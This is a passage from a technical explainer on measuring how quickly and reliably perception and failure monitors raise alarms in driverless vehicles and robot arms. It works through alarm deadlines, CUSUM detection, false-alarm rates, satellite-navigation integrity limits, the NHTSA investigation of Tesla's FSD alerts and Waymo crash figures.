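The filter is the easiest stage to change. Developers add one because a single odd frame is usually harmless. Suppose each fault-free frame had an independent 10% chance of looking suspicious. Runs of four suspicious frames would then occur about every 19 minutes, and runs of five about every three hours. Requiring a fifth frame therefore removes nine in ten false alarms, but the vehicle travels another 1.5 metres before the alarm. With a four-frame filter, the example vehicle would have stopped 25 centimetres short of the car. Real filters remove fewer false alarms because neighbouring frames look alike, so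 a suspicious one is often followed by another.

Smoothing the score can also delay the alarm. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) monitors robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Such a network plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. One of the paper's two detectors measures how much each plan differs from the one before it. Good plans also change occasionally, so the detector uses a running average that keeps 90% of its old value at every step and takes 10% from the new one. If the raw difference suddenly jumps to a new level, the average needs seven steps to cover half of the jump and 22 steps to cover 90%. At ten steps a second, that would be 0.7 and 2.2 seconds. The other detector measures how far the network's internal values are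 from those in the training data. Seligmann and colleagues expect it to warn earlier because it needs no smoothing.

Computation time is easy to overlook when testing a monitor on recordings. Seligmann and colleagues compared their method with three older ones that were too slow to run on a live robot, so the researchers ran those three on replays. A replay can be paused while a slow monitor computes, so the measured detection times leave out this delay unless the testers add it. Running a slow monitor live can also cause failures, because the extra delay disturbs the robot's control and can bring it into situations that weren't in its training data.

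### The alarm deadline

Let D be the distance to a stationary obstacle when the fault begins, v the vehicle's speed, t_r the reaction time from the alarm to full braking, and a the braking. If the alarm comes t seconds into the fault, the vehicle covers v·t before the alarm, another v·t_r before the brakes act, and v²/(2a) while braking. It stops in time if

v·t + v·t_r + v²/(2a) ≤ D.

The alarm deadline is the largest t that satisfies this condition:

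t* = (D − v·t_r − v²/(2a)) / v.

For the stopped car at 40 metres, t* = (40 − 4.5 − 18.75) / 15 = 1.12 seconds. At ten frames a second, the last useful frame is the one at 1.1 seconds, but the monitor raises its alarm at 1.2 seconds, one frame too late.

The monitor still flags 94% of the faulty frames, but it flags none of the twelve frames before the deadline. Without braking, the vehicle would reach the stopped car 2.7 seconds into the 20-second fault. The 173 of 200 faulty frames after that point account for nearly all of the monitor's recall, but they come too late for an alarm to prevent the collision.

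The deadline changes a lot with the situation:

| Situation | Alarm deadline |
|---|---|
| Stopped car at 40 m | 1.1 s |
| Stopped car at 50 m | 1.8 s |
| Stopped car at 30 m | 0.45 s |
| 40 m, slippery road (braking at 4 m/s²) | 0.5 s |
| 40 m, very slippery road (3 m/s²) | already past |
| 40 m, but the vehicle drives at 10 m/s | 2.9 s |
| 40 m, but the car ahead moves at a steady 10 m/s | 7.3 s |

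For a car moving at a steady speed, the formula stays the same with v replaced by the closing speed, here 5 m/s.

On the very slippery road, t* is −0.13 seconds, so even an immediate alarm would be too late. Testers should report such faults separately, because including them lowers every monitor's score equally. Only an alarm before the fault could prevent these collisions, for example one that slows the vehicle while fog is still thickening.

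The car industry has a rule of the same form. ISO 26262, the standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The time to detect the fault plus the time to react to it must fit within this interval. (Satellite navigation has a comparable limit, the time-to-alert.)

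For braking, the interval should end at the last moment when full braking still avoids the collision, which is (40 − 18.75) / 15 = 1.42 seconds after the fault begins. Detection and reaction take 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 seconds, which exceeds the interval by 0.08 seconds, the same amount by which the alarm misses its deadline. If the interval instead ended when the collision would occur without braking, at 2.67 seconds, even an alarm at 1.1 seconds would seem to break the rule, because the vehicle only comes to a standstill after 3.9 seconds. But the vehicle would still stop short of the car, because braking also delays its arrival.

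ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. If a network runs exactly as built but misses a pedestrian because of gaps in its training, ISO 21448 applies instead, though the arithmetic is the same.

### Late alarms still reduce the impact

The example vehicle hits the stopped car, but not at full speed. If the alarm comes after the deadline and the brakes act before the collision, then

impact speed = √(v² − 2a × (D − v × (t + t_r))).

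| Alarm | Impact speed | Share of the original kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | none, stops 25 cm short | 0% |
| 1.2 s | 3.9 m/s | 7% |
| 1.3 s | 5.7 m/s | 15% |
| 1.5 s | 8.3 m/s | 31% |
| 2.0 s | 12.6 m/s | 71% |
| Never | 15 m/s | 100% |

The in-time detection rate, the share of faults for which the alarm beats the deadline, does not distinguish between the last five rows, so it can favour the more dangerous of two monitors. Suppose monitors G and H each face ten faults like this one. G raises its alarm at 1.0 seconds in eight cases and never in the other two. H raises its alarm at 1.0 seconds in six cases and at 1.2 seconds in four. G has the better in-time detection rate, 80% against 60%, but its vehicle has two collisions at 15 m/s, while H's has four at 3.9 m/s, with less than a seventh of the total energy. Most people would prefer H in a car. The choice would be harder if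 the obstacles were pedestrians, since a low-speed collision can still injure someone badly. An evaluation should therefore report impact speeds alongside the in-time detection rate.

The average detection delay has a different weakness because it usually covers only the faults the monitor detects. A monitor that catches half of all faults after 0.3 seconds and misses the rest has a mean delay of 0.3 seconds. Another that catches every fault after 0.8 seconds looks slower, although it would meet the deadline in the example every time. A more useful result is a curve showing the share of all faults that trigger an alarm within 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds and so on. The curve stays below 100% if the monitor misses any faults, and readers with a different vehicle can find the share for their own deadline.

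### The price of a faster alarm

A developer can nearly always make alarms faster by accepting more false ones. The theory of sequential change detection, which began with quality control in factories, describes this trade-off as mean detection delay against mean time between false alarms. Its best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The filter in the example vehicle only counts whether frames are suspicious, while CUSUM also adds up how suspicious they are:

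1. Start with a total of zero.
2. For each new frame, divide the probability of its score during a fault by its probability during sound operation, and take the logarithm. The result is positive if the score points to a fault and negative if it doesn't.
3. Add the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a fixed limit.

Without the reset in step 3, an hour of fault-free driving would build up a large negative total, which a new fault would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

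Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for sound frames and on 1 for faulty ones. The logarithm in step 2 is then simply the score minus 0.5. In this made-up sequence, a fault begins at frame 5 and the limit is 4:

| Frame | Score | Score − 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
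| 5 (fault begins) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2, alarm |

The alarm comes 0.4 seconds after the first faulty frame. No threshold on single-frame scores could separate the sound frames from the faulty ones, because frame 3 is sound but scores higher than faulty frames 6 and 8.

A limit of 4 would be far too low for a vehicle, as it would produce a false alarm about every 34 seconds. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but takes longer to reach. The table below shows how much longer at ten frames a second, using David Siegmund's standard approximation. Its last column assumes a better monitor, with centres two standard deviations apart.

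| Mean time between false alarms | Mean delay, centres 1 apart (AUROC 0.76) | Mean delay, centres 2 apart (AUROC 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.8 s | 0.2 s |
| 1 hour | 1.7 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 hours | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| 100 hours | 2.6 s | 0.6 s |

When false alarms are already rare, making them ten times rarer adds a fixed number of frames to the delay, equal to the natural logarithm of 10 divided by the mean evidence per faulty frame. That evidence is 0.5 for the weaker monitor and 2 for the better one, so the extra delay is about 4.6 frames for the first and 1.2 for the second. Better separation of the scores therefore shortens the delay and reduces how much it grows when false alarms are made rarer.

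With a mean delay equal to the 1.12-second deadline, the weaker monitor would raise a false alarm about every four minutes. Its alarm would still come too late for a large share of the faults because delays vary around their mean, so a developer has to design for the slow detections rather than the average one.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no method has a shorter worst-case mean delay than CUSUM for the same mean time between false alarms. The proof requires independent frames and known score distributions, and neither assumption holds in a vehicle. One stretch of wet road can raise the scores of a hundred fault-free frames in a row, and CUSUM adds them up as if each were independent evidence. Real faults also produce scores whose distribution nobody measured in advance.

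In Yatbaz and colleagues' results for laser scans, the single-frame AUROC was 0.686. Averaging five frames would raise it to about 0.86 if the frames were independent and the scores followed bell curves, but their multi-frame monitor only reached 0.704. That monitor doesn't simply average scores, so the comparison is rough, but neighbouring frames apparently add much less information than independent ones would. The delays in the table are therefore probably optimistic. Developers still have to use recordings of whole drives to set the limit and count false alarms.

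### When one flagged frame counts as a detection

Some evaluations credit the monitor with detecting a whole fault if it flags any frame in it. Researchers who study anomalies in time series use a version called point adjustment, which counts every frame of that fault as detected and then computes precision and recall as usual. The argument for it is that an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating. That can be reasonable for a slowly failing pump, but a vehicle needs the alarm before a deadline.

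The rule also rewards monitors that do nothing useful. Take one that ignores the camera and flags 1% of all frames at random. Its chance of flagging at least one frame in a fault of 200 frames is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%.

The random monitor is therefore credited with detecting 87% of such faults, but it has only an 11% chance of flagging any of the twelve frames before the deadline. In a test set where faults of this length make up a tenth of all frames, point adjustment gives it a recall of 87%, a precision of 91% and an F1-score of 0.89. Without the adjustment, its F1-score is 0.02.

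Point adjustment inflates results more when faults are longer, so a test with a few very long faults can make almost any monitor look good. For the example vehicle's monitor, it would raise recall from 94% to 100%, although the monitor's alarm comes too late for the only fault in the test.

Alarms that begin before the fault also need a rule, because otherwise a monitor whose alarm is always on would have a detection delay of zero for every fault. But counting all early alarms as false would be too strict, since a warning two seconds before the detector loses a car in thickening fog is better than a warning two seconds afterward. The simplest solution is to set a window in advance, say the three seconds before each fault, and credit only alarms that begin in that window or between the start of the fault and its deadline. The window should be short, because random alarms are more likely to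 fall into a long one.

### Lead time in driving simulators

Early driving experiments measured how long before the failure the alarm came, rather than how long after the fault. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) trained a network to reproduce images from normal driving in a simulator. The network reproduces unfamiliar images poorly, so its reproduction error serves as the alarm score. They then changed the driving conditions until the simulated car misbehaved, for instance by leaving the road. Their monitor predicted 77% of these misbehaviours, up to six seconds in advance.

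Six seconds is the longest lead time, so it doesn't show how many warnings came early enough. The lead time that a vehicle needs is easy to compute. For the stationary obstacle, subtracting the alarm deadline from the time of the collision without braking gives

required lead time = D/v − t* = t_r + v/(2a).

The condition no longer depends on the distance D. At 15 m/s, the example vehicle needs an alarm at least 0.3 + 1.25 = 1.55 seconds before it would otherwise hit something, but its monitor gives only 1.47 seconds of warning. At 30 m/s, it would need 2.8 seconds.

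This formula is useful for testing because testers don't have to decide when the fault began. A simulator can record when an unmonitored vehicle crashes, and the tester checks whether the alarm came early enough before the crash. Testers still need to know when the fault began to judge early alarms, since a warning a minute before a crash may be unrelated to it.

### Labelling the start of a failure on robot arms

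Most recent experiments on early warning come from research on failure detectors for robot arms. Researchers normally label each attempt at a task, such as putting a pan on a stove, only as a success or a failure. SAFE, one of the best-known of these detectors, reads the internal values of the network that controls the robot and outputs a score before each movement. It was trained to give high scores throughout every failed attempt, including the opening seconds, before the robot had done anything wrong.

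In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue that these labels teach the detector the wrong timing. They show one example where SAFE's alarm came too early and another where it came too late. They therefore ran three control networks 500 times each across ten long simulated tasks and labelled the start of each failure by hand, checking every attempt frame by frame. They marked a failure as starting when the robot first clearly departed from the task, for example by missing the object, getting stuck, standing idle or moving about at random. From the success rates they report, 517 of the 1,500 attempts failed.

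Labelling every moment by hand takes a lot of work, so Ma and colleagues also tried to train the detector with less hand labelling. They first trained it on warning signs in the robot's own plans, such as disagreement between successive plans or unusually small or large movements. They then had people label only the attempts on which the detector was least certain. *ActProbe* (2026) builds a detector from two such signals, the consistency of the plans and the size of the movements, and so avoids the computing time of methods that sample many plans at each step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tries to find the critical moments from success and failure labels alone. According to Ma and colleagues, its main accuracy results are for whole attempts, so they don't show how precisely it locates a failure in time.

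Hand labels are uncertain because the annotator knows how the attempt ended, and because two people may disagree about when a hesitant movement became a failure. If they disagree by half a second, a reported difference of 0.2 seconds between two monitors could be due to the labelling. For vehicle perception, a program can often label the start of a fault more objectively, as the first frame in which the error exceeds the tolerance from the hazard analysis, although someone still has to decide whether a one-frame recovery ends the fault.

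Scoring whole attempts creates another problem if successful attempts end as soon as the robot finishes but failed ones run until a time limit. A timer that sounds once an attempt has lasted longer than any successful one would then classify every attempt correctly without any data from the robot. Its warnings would be useless because they would come long after most failures began. This delay shows up in detection times but not in AUROC for whole attempts.

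These studies also count false alarms per attempt. Following SAFE, Ma and colleagues set the threshold using successful attempts held out from training. The method, a form of conformal prediction, sets a threshold that only a chosen share of successful attempts, such as 5%, should cross. Their threshold varies over the attempt because scores may normally be higher at difficult moments such as a grasp. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because some of their attempts take much longer than others. A constant threshold also seems better suited to vehicles, since drives have no standard length or order of events.

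### Accurate detectors that warn late

*VLA-FAIL* includes a measure called AUCPDT, which combines precision, recall and detection time over all thresholds. Lower values are better. Seligmann and colleagues tested their detectors on six tasks with real robots, with roughly 80 attempts for each control network, and the measure sometimes ranks methods very differently from a score that ignores time. These are results for one control network, X-VLA, on a task with cups:

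| Detector | What it measures | Area under precision–recall curve (higher is better) | AUCPDT (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Disagreement between many sampled plans | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| ACC | Disagreement between successive single plans | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| VLA-FAIL | ACC and LLMD combined | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Diff | The network's own training error on its plan | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| LLMD | Distance of internal values from training data | 0.78 | 0.33 |

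STAC is the most accurate but has by far the worst AUCPDT. ACC is almost as accurate and has a much better AUCPDT, even though it uses heavy smoothing. LLMD needs no smoothing, but its AUCPDT is worse than ACC's. On a kitchen task with the same network, ACC and LLMD were both perfectly accurate, and LLMD had the better AUCPDT (0.20 against 0.25). Which method warns first therefore depends on the kind of failure as well as the smoothing.

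The published 95% confidence intervals are often very narrow, for example 0.98 to 0.98 for STAC's accuracy in the table. They seem to cover only the randomness in the detectors' calculations, because ACC, whose calculation involves no randomness, has no interval. With about 80 attempts, of which only some failed, the results for a new set of attempts could vary much more than these intervals do.

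AUCPDT is a fairer way to compare methods than accuracy alone, but it averages over thresholds, as AUROC does, and does not include a deadline. Two detectors can have the same AUCPDT even if only one warns before the robot knocks over the cup. Choosing a deadline is harder for a robot arm than for a car because no simple formula gives the last moment when the arm can still save the task. Testers could find that moment by stopping the arm at different times in repeated simulations of the same failure.

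### Tesla's alerts in glare, fog and dust

The most prominent real case of late alarms comes from an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, a perception monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver, who serves as the fallback.

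NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The analysis will examine whether the system can detect degradation and alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By the time of the upgrade, the agency had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash". Tesla's responses included further crashes with missing or late alerts, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

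The formula for lead time shows why such an alert is almost worthless to a driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver needs 2 seconds to notice the alert, look up and start braking. Braking at 6 m/s² adds 2.5 seconds to the required lead time, so the alert has to come at least 4.5 seconds before the projected impact. An automatic fallback with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would need 2.8 seconds.

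Tesla started work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so by that estimate the other six would still have happened as they did. The estimate is also weak evidence about the update in general, because three of nine is compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%, and affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it.

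We can't calculate an in-time detection rate from these cases because they are all crashes, which leaves out every drive on which an alert came early and the driver took over. The crash count may also be too low, since limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA is looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

To settle the question of timing, the agency is asking for much the same breakdown as the delay budget above. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks how long the system takes

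- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it,
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage,
- from first detection to the alert, and
- from the alert to disengagement.

For each crash, Tesla also has to report the speed at impact and the time between the last visibility alert and the crash. A tester needs both numbers to compare an alert's lead time with the driver's reaction time and to judge how much a late alert helped.

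NHTSA measures detection delay from when a condition such as glare comes into view, whereas the definition used so far starts at the perception fault. Glare can be in view for several seconds before it causes a fault, so the same alert can be four seconds late by NHTSA's definition and one second late by the other. The earlier start suits a monitor meant to warn about conditions, but anyone who publishes a delay has to state which start they used.

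In the same request, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and how this affected safety. If drivers take longer to notice a quiet yellow message, the alarm has to come earlier by the same amount to be in time, even though the monitor is no slower. The agency also asks for the monitor's thresholds and its counts of correct and false detections. Where Tesla reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility, it has to describe any trade-off it observed, such as more missed detections.

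An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the timing of alerts before each crash and on false braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In early December 2026, there was still no public sign of a recall or closure.

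## Counting alarms and failures per hour and per mile

The example vehicle has one dangerous perception fault in 100 hours. During the rest of that time, what matters is how often the monitor interrupts the drive for no reason. A false positive rate of 1% per frame doesn't show this directly, but it takes only three steps to convert:

1. At ten frames a second, the vehicle processes 10 × 3,600 = 36,000 frames an hour.
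2. The monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, or 360 frames an hour.
3. If the flagged frames come in bursts of 12, that makes 360 / 12 = 30 false alarms an hour.

Over 100 hours, the monitor raises 3,000 false alarms, or 30 an hour, and one alarm for a real dangerous fault. At 15 m/s, the vehicle covers 33.6 miles in an hour, so the monitor raises about 0.9 false alarms a mile.

The same formula gives the false positive rate needed to meet a target. For one false alarm per 100 hours, with errors in bursts of 12 frames, the monitor can wrongly flag only 12 of 3.6 million frames, or one in 300,000.

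### Bursts, gaps and filters

The burst length of 12 frames is also a made-up number, and the result depends heavily on it. It has to be measured by running the monitor on whole drives, because a test set of separate images can't show how long a burst lasts. The table shows four ways the same 1% could be spread over an hour. The last column shows the effect of adding a filter that passes on an alarm only after five flagged frames in a row.

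| Wrongly flagged frames | False alarms per hour | Per mile | Per hour with the extra filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 356 | 10.6 | 0.000004 |
| Bursts of exactly 12 | 30 | 0.9 | 30 |
| Bursts of varying length, 12 on average | 30 | 0.9 | 21 |
| Bursts of exactly 120 | 3 | 0.09 | 3 |

If frames were independent, the filter would leave one false alarm in 32 years of continuous driving. With bursts of exactly 12 frames, it removes none, because every burst is long enough to pass. It only shortens each alarm to eight frames. The false positive rate per frame therefore falls from 1% to 0.67%, which looks like progress, while the vehicle brakes for no reason as often as before. Alarms for real faults also come 0.4 seconds later. (The row with varying lengths assumes that a burst is equally likely to end at every frame.)

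The monitor may also miss some frames within a burst. Suppose it flags four frames, misses two, flags four, misses two and flags four more. If the alarm ends at the first unflagged frame, this burst counts as three alarms, and the vehicle has 90 alarms an hour instead of 30. Most developers would hold the alarm for a while after the last flagged frame, so that the burst counts as one alarm. But a long hold time also merges unrelated bursts. If 30 bursts an hour occur at random moments, holding each alarm for a minute reduces the count to about 18 an hour, with no change in the network's errors or the monitor's scores.

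The hold time should therefore match how long the fallback takes. If the vehicle needs 20 seconds to brake, check its surroundings and get back to speed, a second burst within those 20 seconds doesn't cause a second stop, so it makes sense to count both as one alarm. Whatever hold time the developer chooses, a published alarm rate is hard to interpret unless the hold time is reported with it.

A higher frame rate raises the alarm rate only through errors that are independent from frame to frame. Going from 10 to 30 frames a second triples the number of frames per hour, but if low sun confuses the monitor for 1.2 seconds at a time, each burst also has three times as many frames, and the alarm rate stays at 30 an hour.

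### Hours, miles or missions

Hours are a natural unit for faults that arise with time, such as a camera overheating or a lens misting up, which can happen while the vehicle is stopped at a red light. Miles suit things the vehicle encounters along the road, such as tunnels, parked lorries and pedestrians. For a landing aircraft or a robot picking up objects, the natural unit is one landing or one grasp.

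A vehicle's false alarms usually have a mixture of causes, so no single unit fits them all. Suppose that 12 of the 30 false alarms an hour come from noise in the camera and the other 18 from bridges that cast confusing shadows. A change of speed then has these effects:

| Speed | False alarms per hour | False alarms per mile | Frames wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s | 21 | 1.25 | 1% |
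| 15 m/s | 30 | 0.89 | 1% |
| 30 m/s | 48 | 0.72 | 1% |

Slowing down to 7.5 m/s makes the monitor look 30% better per hour and 40% worse per mile. The vehicle meets half as many bridges in an hour, but it takes twice as long to cover a mile, so camera noise has twice as long to cause an alarm. The false positive rate per frame doesn't change, because the vehicle passes half as many bridges per hour but spends twice as long in the shadow of each. A developer can predict the alarm rate at any speed from the separate rates for bridges and camera noise, but not from the total alone.

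Changing the route or the task can have a similar effect. If a drone's monitor overlooks an unsafe landing zone once in 1,000 landings, landing ten times an hour instead of once makes the risk per hour ten times higher, although the risk per landing stays the same. If 5% of a robot arm's successful attempts cause a false alarm, an arm that makes an attempt every 30 seconds and nearly always succeeds would have about six false alarms an hour, which is a lot for the person who has to check on it. At one attempt every five minutes, it would have about 0.6 an hour.

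It is also better to report events per hour or mile than the time or distance between events. The driverless taxi company Waymo explains that differences between such intervals are easy to misread. Extending the time between false alarms from two minutes to four spares passengers 15 false alarms an hour. The same two-minute increase, from 60 minutes to 62, spares them only one false alarm in about 31 hours.

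### Splitting rates by conditions

An overall rate depends on the mix of conditions during the test. The example vehicle's 30 false alarms an hour could be made up like this:

| Condition | Hours driven | False alarms | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90 | 1,800 | 20 |
| Clear night | 8 | 720 | 90 |
| Fog | 2 | 480 | 240 |
| All | 100 | 3,000 | 30 |

The monitor raises a false alarm every 15 seconds in fog, but the average rate doesn't show this. In a winter test with ten hours of fog and 82 hours of clear daytime weather, the same monitor would average 48 false alarms an hour. A new monitor with a fifth fewer false alarms in every condition would average 38 an hour in that test, so it would look worse than the old one did in summer.

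The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, requires a vehicle to recognise the limits of the conditions it was designed for. These include rain, snow, fog, time of day, light intensity and type of road, and they are a starting point for the categories. The vehicle could therefore log both its alarms and its driving hours in each condition, so that a count of alarms in fog, for example, can be converted to a rate.

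Crash statistics often lack this information. Waymo adjusts its human comparison rates for where its taxis drive, because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix (6.71 against 1.95 per million miles). It can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night, because the available mileage data are annual averages.

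### Integrity and continuity in satellite navigation

Aviation has long set separate limits for missed warnings and for interruptions. In the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), run by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ground stations at precisely known positions measure errors in GPS signals, and the system broadcasts corrections and error bounds to aircraft. An aircraft's receiver uses these to calculate a protection level, a distance that the error in the aircraft's position should almost never exceed. If the protection level is larger than the operation allows, the receiver alerts the pilot that the operation isn't available.

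The FAA's *GPS WAAS PS* (2008), the system's performance standard, gives these limits for LPV-200, a landing approach with vertical guidance down to 200 feet above the ground:

| Term | Meaning | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | Largest position error the operation tolerates | 40 m horizontal, 35 m vertical |
| Time-to-alert | Longest time from the start of an excessive error to the alert | 6.2 seconds |
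| Integrity risk | Chance that the error exceeds the protection level for longer than the time-to-alert without a warning | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach (150 seconds) |
| Continuity risk | Chance of losing the service without advance notice, if it worked at the start | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |

All four have a counterpart in a perception monitor. The alert limit corresponds to the tolerance that defines a perception fault. The time-to-alert corresponds to the alarm deadline, although a vehicle's deadline changes with speed and distance. Integrity risk corresponds to the rate of dangerous faults with no timely alarm. Continuity risk corresponds to the rate of unexpected interruptions from both justified and false alarms, since the pilot loses guidance either way.

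Converting the limits to hours gives a sense of how far the example vehicle is from them:

- The continuity limit allows one interruption in about 520 hours of approaches. With 30 false alarms an hour, the vehicle has roughly 15,000 times as many, and a 12% chance of at least one in any 15 seconds.
- The integrity limit allows one missed warning in about 208,000 hours of approaches. The vehicle had one late alarm in 100 hours, a rate about 2,000 times as high, though a single event is weak evidence.

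The choice of exposure also affects how risk limits compare. The FAA limits integrity risk to 10⁻⁷ per hour for cruising flight and 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. A flight normally has only one approach, so the limits allow the same risk from the approach as from two hours of cruising. Per hour, however, the approach limit is equivalent to 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 48 times the cruising limit.

EGNOS, Europe's counterpart to WAAS, has had more trouble with continuity than with integrity. According to the European GNSS Service Centre, EGNOS meets the international integrity requirement for such approaches, but commits to a continuity risk of 10⁻⁴ per 15 seconds in the core of its area and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in most of the rest. Over a 150-second approach, that is about one interruption in 1,000 approaches in the core and one in 200 in most of the rest, compared with one in 12,500 under the international requirement.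 International guidance still allows airports to publish such approaches if local authorities take measures to cope with interruptions. Putting integrity before continuity is sensible when the fallback is safe, as it is for a pilot who loses guidance and can break off the approach and climb away. It suits a car on a motorway less well, because stopping there is risky.

Even these official continuity commitments exclude days with unusually strong disturbances in the upper atmosphere, when satellite signals are hardest to correct. For a road vehicle, this would be like reporting the alarm rate without foggy days.

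The definitions are easier to apply to perception than the numbers are. WAAS engineers can list the main sources of error, such as satellite clocks, orbits and the upper atmosphere, and calculate a bound for each. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a neural network can miss a pedestrian. The FAA bases its claim that WAAS meets its integrity limit on an analysis of the design rather than a count of missed warnings. According to its 2008 standard, the agency didn't track continuity.

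### Targets for driverless cars and emergency braking

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a footnote gives a total of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an "indicative" value for bringing comparable services to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it rules out unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking but did not change the footnote.

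The JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains in its guidance that the figure comes from overall EU accident data. The figure doesn't reflect how well careful, competent drivers perform, which manufacturers should consider under the regulation where data exist. The JRC lists injury rate, collision rate and impact energy as possible alternatives.

At the example vehicle's speed, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in about 336 million miles. A vehicle that drives twice as fast would have to travel twice as far per death to meet the same hourly target.

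A target for the whole vehicle has to be broken down before it is useful for a monitor. Suppose that half of the example vehicle's dangerous faults would end in a collision if no alarm came, and that one such collision in 50 would kill someone. With one dangerous fault in 100 hours, this gives

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁴ deaths per hour without a monitor.

To reach 10⁻⁷, the monitor could miss at most one dangerous fault in 1,000, even if nothing else in the vehicle killed anyone. If perception faults may account for only a tenth of the target, the limit is one in 10,000. No monitor described so far comes close to that, so most of the improvement would have to come from making dangerous faults rarer.

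The JRC guidance permits this kind of breakdown if harm requires several failures at once and these are to some degree independent. Perception and its monitor often won't fail independently. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangerous faults in clear weather but half of those in fog, and a fifth of all dangerous faults occur in fog. It then misses 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8% of all dangerous faults, about eleven times the clear-weather rate.

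Rules for automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to react, also cover false activation, but with pass-or-fail tests. The US standard FMVSS 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, has two. The car drives over a steel plate in one test and between two parked cars in the other, and in both the system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's braking.

These situations are likely to provoke false braking, so they are useful for finding particular weaknesses, but they give little information about how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. If the plate and the parked cars didn't confuse the example vehicle's monitor, it would raise no false alarms in two 100-metre runs about 89% of the time, even though it raises 30 an hour on the road.

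### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

Waymo publishes the most extensive crash rates for driverless cars. Its latest figures, announced on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
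| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo, or in the human driver's car | 0.05 | 1.06 |

The differences are large, but their size depends on definitions. About 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human rate for any injury upward. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. The other human rates are not corrected, which if anything understates Waymo's advantage.

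The rate also depends on what counts as one event. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3 figure.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes with automation engaged were serious enough that police would normally record them. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.3 per million miles. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo's mileage was available.

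These rates reflect the combined effect of perception, planning, the monitor, the fallback, maintenance and other drivers' behaviour, so none of them measures a perception monitor by itself. The newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes. The one it found most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off, and no perception monitor would have prevented it.

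A good crash rate can even go with a poor monitor. Take two imaginary fleets:

| | Fleet K | Fleet L |
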